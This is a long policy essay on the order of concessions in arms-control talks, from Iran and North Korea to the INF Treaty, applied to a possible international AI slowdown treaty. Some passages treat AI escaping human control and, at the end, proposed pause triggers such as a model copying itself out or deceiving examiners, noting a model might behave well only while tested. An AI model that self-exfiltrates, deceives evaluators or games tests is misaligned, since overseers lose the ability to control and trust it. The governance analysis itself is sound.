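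In June the two sides tried another interim deal. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the draft would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but the two governments still had to agree on how. Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reports that they gave themselves 60 days to reach a permanent agreement. Fighting resumed after three weeks, when Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Unlike the 2013 freeze, this deal put off the dispute over uranium and depended on two countries at war trusting each other in the meantime.

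By late November, both sides wanted assurances first. Washington insisted on written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further, and insisted on keeping the uranium in Iran. Trump, who had withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, wanted one that no later president could reverse, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran* (2026).

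Any new deal will also be harder to verify. In 2015 inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had declared and where it was. They last had a reliable figure on 13 June 2025, when they estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. If Iran now diluted 400 kilograms, inspectors could watch and still not know whether another 40 remained hidden.

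### The North Korean freeze of 1994

North Korea's first bomb material was plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and has to be extracted at a reprocessing plant. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. They demanded access to two waste sites to check, and in 1993 North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the summer of 1994 President Clinton considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations.

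In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program immediately. In return, the United States agreed to wait several years for an account of the plutonium North Korea had already produced.

| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| From November 1994 | Freezes its reactor, two larger unfinished ones and the reprocessing plant, under inspection | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year |
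| Before the first new reactor gets its nuclear parts | Lets inspectors settle how much plutonium it made | Deliver the parts |
| When the second new reactor is complete | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants | Have supplied two modern power reactors, the first due in 2003 |

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. The CIA later estimated that the two larger reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 45 bombs at 6 kilograms each. The reactors decayed so badly during the freeze that North Korea never finished them.

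The rest of the deal went poorly. Oil often arrived late, and builders didn't pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. North Korea had also been secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002 and believed it had admitted it, though North Korea later denied making the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and extracted plutonium from 8,000 stored fuel rods, enough for perhaps five bombs.

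The uranium work was a serious breach, but it was probably years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium was available within months. Washington ended the oil shipments and so lost its leverage over the plutonium, which was the more urgent danger.

### Dismantlement first and "action for action"

The Bush administration wanted the "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement" of North Korea's entire nuclear programme. Its most detailed offer, in June 2004, would have let other countries send oil once North Korea promised to dismantle the programme, but would have withheld most American benefits until the dismantling was complete. North Korea wanted compensation for freezing the programme. In February 2005, it announced that it had nuclear weapons.

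In September 2005 the United States and North Korea, with China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, agreed on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons, and the others promised energy, security assurances and better relations. They put off discussing a new power reactor until "an appropriate time". Within a day North Korea announced that it needed the reactor before it would dismantle anything, while the Americans expected dismantlement first, so the two sides still disagreed about the order of specific steps.

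That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and about $25 million of North Korean funds were frozen there. Because of this, North Korea stayed away from further talks, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Four months later the United States accepted a step-for-step deal.

| When | North Korea | The other five countries |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Shuts down Yongbyon and readmits inspectors | Supply 50,000 tonnes of oil, after the United States helps return the frozen money |
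| From November 2007 | Disables its main plutonium plants, completing 8 of 11 agreed steps | Supply about three-quarters of a promised million tonnes of oil or equivalent aid |
| June 2008 | Declares its plutonium and blows up the reactor's cooling tower | The United States lifts some trade restrictions |
| October 2008 | Resumes disabling after a two-month halt | The United States removes North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

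### The collapse over verification

The 2007 agreements required North Korea to declare its nuclear programmes but included no procedure for checking the declaration. In June 2008 the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that Washington had moved verification from the third phase to the second. It now wanted North Korea to accept a plan for checking the declaration, including soil and waste samples, before the United States removed it from its terrorism list. North Korea replied that it had not agreed to this at that stage. In August it stopped disabling its nuclear plants and began to restore them.

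An American envoy went to Pyongyang in October and returned with a partly oral understanding. Washington took North Korea off the list, but in December North Korea refused to agree in writing to sampling. The United States then wanted to withhold oil until it did. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second bomb.

The American demand for sampling was probably sincere. Investigators had found traces of highly enriched uranium on papers that North Korea had handed over, and in 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. But the demand changed the order of steps in a deal already under way. If the October 2007 text had made sampling a condition for leaving the American terrorism list, North Korea might have refused to sign, and the other parties would have discovered the problem before sending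 most of the oil. The Iran agreement later included that kind of detail in its text.

North Korea's intentions had perhaps changed as well. Its leader, Kim Jong Il, had a stroke in August 2008 and soon began arranging for his son to succeed him. Letting foreigners take samples from the country's most valuable military plants would have been riskier during a succession.

### Hanoi

By the time Trump met the son, Kim Jong Un, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea had tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb and missiles that could reach the United States. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted the deal to cover all the weapons and other nuclear plants too. The two left early without a deal.

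Trump had good reasons to refuse Kim's terms. They would have given up most of the economic pressure on North Korea while leaving it with all its existing bombs and at least one enrichment plant outside Yongbyon. But a smaller exchange was possible, such as inspectors at Yongbyon in return for permission to export some coal or textiles. Negotiators met again in Stockholm that October, but North Korea walked out. By 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. That September Kim set his own precondition for talks, that the United States stop demanding denuclearisation.

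### Reaching a deal and keeping it

Demanding suspension and dismantlement first had blocked agreement. North Korea had refused for more than four years to dismantle first, but it shut down Yongbyon within five months of the February 2007 deal. Iran had refused for seven years to suspend enrichment in return for incentives. It signed an interim deal soon after the Americans accepted some enrichment, though the pressure of sanctions and a new president were probably needed too.

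None of this made the deals durable. The 1994 freeze lasted eight years, the 2007 deal less than two, and the 2015 agreement 28 months before the United States left. North Korea's secret enrichment undermined the first, and missing verification terms undermined the second. The agreement with Iran had detailed inspections and Iran was complying, but a new American president left because he thought the terms were bad. Better sequencing could have helped with the verification dispute of 2008, but it could not have bound a president who had the legal power to leave.

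Small steps limit what each side loses when a deal fails only if both can take back roughly equal amounts. The North Koreans could restart a frozen reactor within months, but nobody could recover the oil they had burned. In 2018, Iran's concessions were the harder ones to undo. This helps explain why American critics demanded dismantlement up front after the first deal failed, and why Iran demanded guarantees after the second.

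### The case against partial deals

Opponents of partial deals argue that they reward delay. In 2006 the six powers wanted Iran to stop running about 330 centrifuges, and in 2015 they let it enrich uranium with 5,060. North Korea got oil for freezing Yongbyon in 1994 and again for disabling it in 2007, then offered it as a concession for a third time in Hanoi. A government that sees its rivals offer more as its programme grows has reason to expand it before negotiating. Partial deals can also leave the most dangerous things in place, including finished bombs, hidden plants and scientists who know how to build more.

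Libya is the usual counterexample. In December 2003 it agreed to give up its whole nuclear programme, and within months American aircraft had taken away much of the equipment. But Libya had hardly any working centrifuges, so it gave up far less than Iran or North Korea would have. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason not to disarm first.

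The objection about delay has some merit, because Iran got better terms in 2015 than anyone had offered it in 2006. But refusing a partial deal punishes delay only if the programme can't grow in the meantime, and most of the growth that improved Iran's bargaining position happened without any deal, under both American policies. Iran might have settled for 3,000 centrifuges in 2005, before it was running them at scale, though the Europeans could not have known whether it would stop there.

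The danger of leaving capacity in place is harder to answer, and North Korea's secret uranium work is the best example. Because inspectors were confined to one site, North Korea had time to develop another route to a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran handled this better because inspectors also monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops and could ask to visit undeclared sites.

Since 2018 the United States has in effect tested the alternative on Iran, giving up a partial deal to seek one that ended enrichment altogether. By June 2025 Iran had gone from 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent to a far more dangerous stock enriched to 60 percent. The United States and Israel then used force, which destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich. But the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* warns that the attacks may have ruined the chances of an effective deal for years.

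## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table compares the arms control cases. Its last column gives the explanation that best competes with the order of the steps.

| Case | Order demanded | By whom | Dropped? | Result | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1932–34 | Security before arms cuts | France | Not entirely; by 1933 France wanted a trial of inspection first | No treaty | Hitler would have rearmed anyway |
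| Atomic energy, 1946–55 | Control before the US gave up its bombs; a ban before control | United States; Soviet Union | The Soviet Union dropped its demand in 1948 | No treaty | Stalin wanted a bomb and Washington wanted to keep its own |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Agreed inspections before a full ban | United States and Britain | Negotiators avoided the issue by leaving out underground tests | Partial ban after ten days of talks | Each side gave up much less |
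| Vienna troop talks, 1973–89 | Agreed troop figures before cuts | NATO | Mostly, in 1985 | No treaty | Neither side badly needed one |
| Stockholm and CFE, 1983–90 | Notices and observers before cuts | France, then all 35 states | No | Both agreements reached | Gorbachev wanted cuts anyway |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | A ban before inspections | Western governments settled for it | Later talks on inspections failed | Treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | The Soviet Union would have built the weapons anyway |
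| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Cuts before any treaty | United States, then Soviet Union | No | Both sides withdrew most of the weapons | Neither military had much use for them |
| Iran, 2006–15 | Suspension before full talks | United States and partners | In 2009 | Deals in 2013 and 2015; the US left in 2018 | Sanctions and Rouhani's election |
| North Korea, 2002–07 | Dismantlement before most rewards | United States | Between 2005 and 2007 | Reactor shut down in 2007 | The 2006 nuclear test made waiting look worse |
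| North Korea, 2008 | Sampling before the next reward | United States | Partly, that October | Deal collapsed | Kim Jong Il's stroke |

### Patterns in a small sample

In six of these cases (Geneva, atomic energy, the full test ban, Vienna, Iran, and North Korea before 2005), a government insisted on a strict order for years. None produced a lasting agreement while the demand stood. Such a demand can block a deal by itself, but dropping it is seldom enough to produce one, because another disagreement often emerges, usually about how much inspectors can see. This happened after the Soviet concession of 1948 and NATO's in 1985.

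Negotiators had more success when they changed what the agreement covered. They left underground tests out of the partial test ban, and at Stockholm they negotiated over military exercises instead of troop numbers. This left the hardest problem unsolved.

This pattern is limited evidence. If three-quarters of all arms talks fail whatever order the parties insist on, six failures out of six would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The six cases are also not a random sample, because historians write more about long and bitter quarrels than about talks where everyone quickly agreed on what to do first. Nor are they independent, since the United States took part in all of them and the diplomats in Stockholm had watched the talks in Vienna fail.

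Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and the table includes roughly ten of them. Counting successes and failures in such a small sample cannot settle much. A theory of why governments accept inspections in one case and refuse them in another is more useful, because readers can check it against the details of each case.

### Transparent enough and safe enough

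Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because states refuse inspections that would also reveal things useful to an enemy in a war. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors go anywhere. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected side unsafe.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms in whatever the two are disputing, and the other does not arm. If the watcher detects cheating, the deal ends. A deal without inspections is possible only if

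δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the discount factor, which measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, using only its own intelligence.
- S is the surplus, the total value that both sides gain by having a deal.
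- W is what conflict would be worth to the cheat once it had the new weapon.
- V is what the cheat would get if the watcher caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of trying.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose. It forfeits its reward if the effort succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the watcher detects the effort first. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain, where W − V is the prize for success.

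With a discount factor of 0.9, a success chance of 0.1, a cost of 0.05, a surplus of 1 and a prize of 5, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.40. The left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the watcher must detect at least 38 percent of cheating attempts. With a prize of 7, it must detect about 60 percent. The prize cannot exceed 10 in this example, because that is the value of everything the two sides are disputing, now and in the future. Even with a prize of 10, detecting 94 percent of attempts would be enough.

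If satellites and spies cannot detect cheating at the required rate, the other state has to admit inspectors. More access makes cheating easier to detect but also improves the watcher's prospects in a war. At some point the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose the watcher needs a 60 percent detection rate and would turn on the other state once access raised the rate to 70 percent. Any access that yields a rate between the two will work, but no deal is possible if the watcher would turn at 50 percent.

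Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always make a deal, however large the prize. In their model, a large prize is an obstacle only because it calls for more intrusive inspections. The result depends on treating each government as a single actor that knows its own interests, so the model doesn't account for a senate that rejects a treaty or a new president who abandons one.

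### The evidence for the trade-off

The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, because reservists look like civilians and a factory that makes airliners can switch to bombers. Those limits needed inspectors. At Geneva, Britain resisted the inspections France needed, as well as the guarantees France wanted. Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its military supplies had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had seen it, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them.

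The INF Treaty is better evidence, because the weapons and the two countries stayed the same while the inspections changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The Americans later suggested access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The treaty followed in 1987. However, Gorbachev had come to power by then, and the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals' secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence.

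Iraq is the most disputed example. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at sites like the palaces, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

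Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off there would have been a deal and no war in 2003. That is hard to accept in full, because inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider access and found no stockpiles, and the United States still invaded four months later. By then Washington may have wanted a new government in Iraq more than it wanted proof.

Several other cases fit the model. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at military exercises in the same year that it resisted them in its barracks, and the 2015 agreement with Iran gave inspectors regular access to civilian nuclear plants but not to military bases. The Biological Weapons Convention fits poorly, because governments signed it although they could not detect cheating from outside and had no right to inspect. Under the model, such a deal should not exist. Perhaps Western governments valued these weapons so little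 that they were willing to accept an unreliable promise.

Nancy Gallagher's history of the test ban puts more weight on domestic politics, because opponents of a treaty can always demand stricter checks. Coe and Vaynman reply that such demands hurt negotiations only because the other side has security reasons to refuse them. Both explanations seem to be right for the test ban talks.

The trade-off also depends on the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when armies and companies also use the technology for many other purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs, but it usually stands apart from other military work, so inspectors can monitor it without learning much about tanks or aircraft. Spacecraft are harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because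 one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the armed forces rely on satellites for navigation, targeting and intelligence. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly from the late 1970s onwards. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the Space Shuttle, while American officials thought inspections would reveal too much.

### Political change and how long deals last

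The trade-off helps explain which deals are possible more than when they happen. Vaynman argues that political upheaval often creates openings for deals because it makes a rival harder to predict. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign. When the rival has a new leader or a domestic crisis, the government is less certain, and a closely monitored deal may be worth the risk.

Suppose a government gains 6 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats, and strict inspections would cut that loss to 4. If the government thinks cheating is 90 percent likely, the deal is worth −3 even with inspections. If an upheaval lowers that estimate to 50 percent, the deal is worth 1 with inspections and −2 without them. The deal with inspections is then worth taking, even though the government still thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not.

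Political upheaval may improve the odds of an arms control agreement on average, as Vaynman claims. Gorbachev's advisers studied Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and a bad midterm election. Months later, in September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December. Rouhani's election in 2013 also preceded the nuclear agreement with Iran. But Hitler's rise ended the chance of a deal at Geneva, and Trump's first election led to the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement. Even when upheaval does improve the odds, negotiators can benefit only if they have something ready when it comes.

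Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reject another demand about what must come first, that a country must answer for past cheating before anyone signs a new deal with it. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States complained but negotiated the INF Treaty anyway, and the two sides did not resolve the violations until 1989. If Washington had insisted on resolving them first, it might have missed the chance to conclude the INF Treaty.

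New START shows how a successful treaty can weaken before it expires. It took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two countries extended it once, in 2021, for the five years that the text allowed, and it expired after 15 years, in February 2026, without a successor. Its inspections lasted only nine years. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

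The AI Futures Project gives an international AI slowdown roughly even odds of lasting ten years, which implies about a 35 percent chance of lasting 15. New START lasted longer than ten years, and its inspections lasted slightly less. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, the North Korean freeze eight, and American sanctions relief for Iran just over two. These lifetimes are compatible with the project's estimate but vary too much to confirm it. They suggest that an AI agreement should not depend on decades of uninterrupted inspection.

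### What AI changes

A hidden superintelligence might let a country dominate every other country, while a hidden stock of tanks gives it only a limited advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would bring complete domination, but governments will act on what they believe, and many people in Washington and in the AI companies talk as if the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest.

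AI could also help a secret project succeed sooner by doing some of the research. But an AI system that escapes human control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower version of this danger, in which competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take back control. A government that believes in these dangers should value winning less and a deal more.

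The next table applies Coe and Vaynman's condition to invented numbers for these changes. The discount factor and the cost of cheating stay the same.

| Situation | Prize | Chance of success per period | Surplus from a deal | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 10% | 1 | 38% |
| Larger prize | 7 | 10% | 1 | 60% |
| Faster secret project | 5 | 20% | 1 | 93% |
| Both governments fear that the winner would suffer too | 4 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
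| Faster secret project and shared fear | 4 | 20% | 2 | 22% |

Doubling the speed of a secret project matters more here than making the prize 40 percent larger. Shared fear offsets both, mainly because a deal that prevents a disaster is worth more to everyone. Evidence of danger can therefore partly replace inspection, but only if both governments believe it. A government that dismisses the danger still values the prize at 5 or 7, so its rival has to watch it as closely as that value requires.

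The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how strict the limit is. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden bombs add little to a hundred. The same reasoning supports Kokotajlo's worry that hidden chips would matter far more if the world had given up the rest. A strict halt therefore needs better monitoring than a slowdown that leaves both sides with capable systems, though the slowdown brings them closer to the dangerous technology.

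Big data centres resemble battleships in being slow to build and hard to hide. The work inside them is more like the interwar aircraft industry, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and the same model can write accounting software or break into a bank. Armies, companies and hospitals all use AI, so inspecting a model closely could reveal secrets unrelated to a treaty. A general agreement on military AI would be very hard to verify, but limits on chips and large training runs have better prospects.

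Governments could instead forbid visible acts, such as AI attacks on power grids, without limiting the systems themselves. This would require much less inspection, but governments would discover a violation only after it had done harm, which would be too late if it came from a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

Limits on AI also go out of date faster than limits on tanks, such as those in the 1990 CFE treaty, because better algorithms let a training run of a fixed size produce a more capable model each year. A country could obey the original limit and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent. The two governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and each revision could start a new argument about who moves first. The CFE treaty needed updating only once after the Cold War, and the new version never took effect.

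Private companies do most AI development. This may make inspections easier to accept, because a civilian firm's buildings usually contain fewer military secrets than an army base, but the companies have valuable secrets of their own. A government can order its army to disband a division, but it may need a new law to order a company to stop a training run. Some domestic regulation therefore has to be in place before a treaty takes effect, though not before talks begin.

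### When safer technology invites more risk

Putting safety research first doesn't always reduce danger in a race, even if it makes the technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes states that must choose between deploying a powerful technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If rivals are holding back from the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer may tempt them to deploy.

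In a simplified example, a government can deploy a cautious system with a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of losing the race, or a powerful one that cuts the chance of losing to 10 percent. The government counts a disaster as a loss of 100. If losing the race counts as 30, the cautious system has an expected loss of 5 + 15, or 20. The powerful system's expected loss is 3 plus its risk of disaster in percentage points, so the government prefers it if that risk is below 17 percent.

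| Cost of losing the race | Powerful system's risk before research | Choice and risk before | Powerful system's risk after research | Choice and risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | Cautious, 5% | 15% | Powerful, 15% |
| 60 | 20% | Powerful, 20% | 15% | Powerful, 15% |
| 30 | 20% | Cautious, 5% | 2% | Powerful, 2% |

In the first row, successful safety research triples the danger. In the second, the government hates losing so much that it would have deployed the powerful system anyway, so the research makes everyone safer. In the last row, a breakthrough is large enough to make the powerful system safer than the cautious one. The perverse result therefore applies when safety progress is modest and the rivals are still showing some restraint. If AI companies are already deploying the most capable systems they can build, as their critics say, this result gives them little reason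 to do less safety research.

It does matter for an agreement that is working. Suppose the United States and China are both holding back AI development and researchers find a method that removes a quarter of the risk. Companies will call for higher limits, and the resulting systems could be more dangerous than current ones. Tying the limits to the remaining risk would prevent this, but a promise to resume after "progress on safety" would not. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model, also warns that technical research alone may not be enough.

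The same model applies to the debate over America's lead. If two countries are very hostile and one is slightly behind, the follower may cut corners on safety because it has no other way to win, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. If the rivals are less hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower tends to wait, and the danger rises if it catches up. Anthropic's hope for a lead of one or two years makes more sense if that is long enough to discourage China from cutting corners. A lead of a few months while relations are bad could be the most dangerous combination.

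### Working on both at once

Carlsmith supports a serious effort to restrain AI development but disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to give up technical research and work only for a ban. Giving up research makes sense only if humanity has almost no chance without a halt of several decades. Without such a halt, companies will build more capable systems after a short pause or none, and it will matter a great deal whether anyone knows how to make them safe. But if alignment turns out to be hard, researchers will need more time than a race allows, and Carlsmith writes that anyone who opposes all restraint has to accept that "our plan is to die" in that case.

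Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that the next generation of researchers could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, which is longer than governments could rely on chip controls to prevent dangerous AI. He would therefore spend the time on alignment research, including research by AI systems.

Unlike a plain halt, this flexible approach requires somebody to judge whether further development is safe enough, and that may require seeing how the new system works. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. It is much harder to find an international panel that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their best algorithms. A leak would speed up any secret project and shorten the time that the agreement can last. So allowing development to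 continue makes restraint more attractive but worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Plan A avoids part of this problem by publishing the research, but then the leading country gives away its lead in algorithms.

Carlsmith also worries about the power that effective restraint would require. A body that only approves or rejects what companies propose is like an aviation regulator, which does not own the aircraft. But if the governments merged all development into one project, or one country enforced the limits through military superiority, whoever ran the arrangement could become very hard to remove. Carlsmith regards this as one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good.

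Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain that needs less central power. The country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Both have a reason to keep the bargain because the exchange continues. The United States could, for example, share advanced medical AI with China for as long as China let inspectors confirm that it was not training above an agreed limit. The United States would still need to show some restraint, since an American system could also escape control. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. This is another reason to start talks before one side has nearly won or the other has caught up.

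The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would make pauses in development depend on risk assessments, instead of fixing whether stabilization or safety progress comes first. Countries, including the United States and China, would agree on a compute threshold. For models above it, government AI safety institutes would examine each model at intervals during development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. The institutes could require the developer to make a detailed case that the risks were below a set level. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes could also revise the threshold as algorithms improved.

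Governments could sign such a treaty without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that expects no serious danger can sign believing the pause will never happen, while a more worried one can sign because it thinks the pause will come soon. This is an advantage over a halt, which requires both to be worried at the start, and over a promise to talk later, which doesn't commit them to anything.

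The hard part is testing whether an AI model meets a risk limit. The American nuclear regulator can set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor core will suffer damage, because engineers have long experience of how reactors fail. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a new AI model nearly as precisely. Suppose an American institute put the chance that a Chinese model would escape control at 3 percent and a Chinese institute put it at 0.1 percent. If the limit were 1 percent, China would see a demand for a pause as an attempt to hold it back, and the United States would see China's refusal as cheating.

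The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on specific tests before either knew whose model would fail first. A model might trigger a pause if it copied itself to an outside computer during a trial, or if it deceived its examiners above an agreed rate. These tests would miss some dangers, and a model that detected a test could behave well until the test ended. The institutes would have to keep improving the tests, so the treaty would need safety research from the start.
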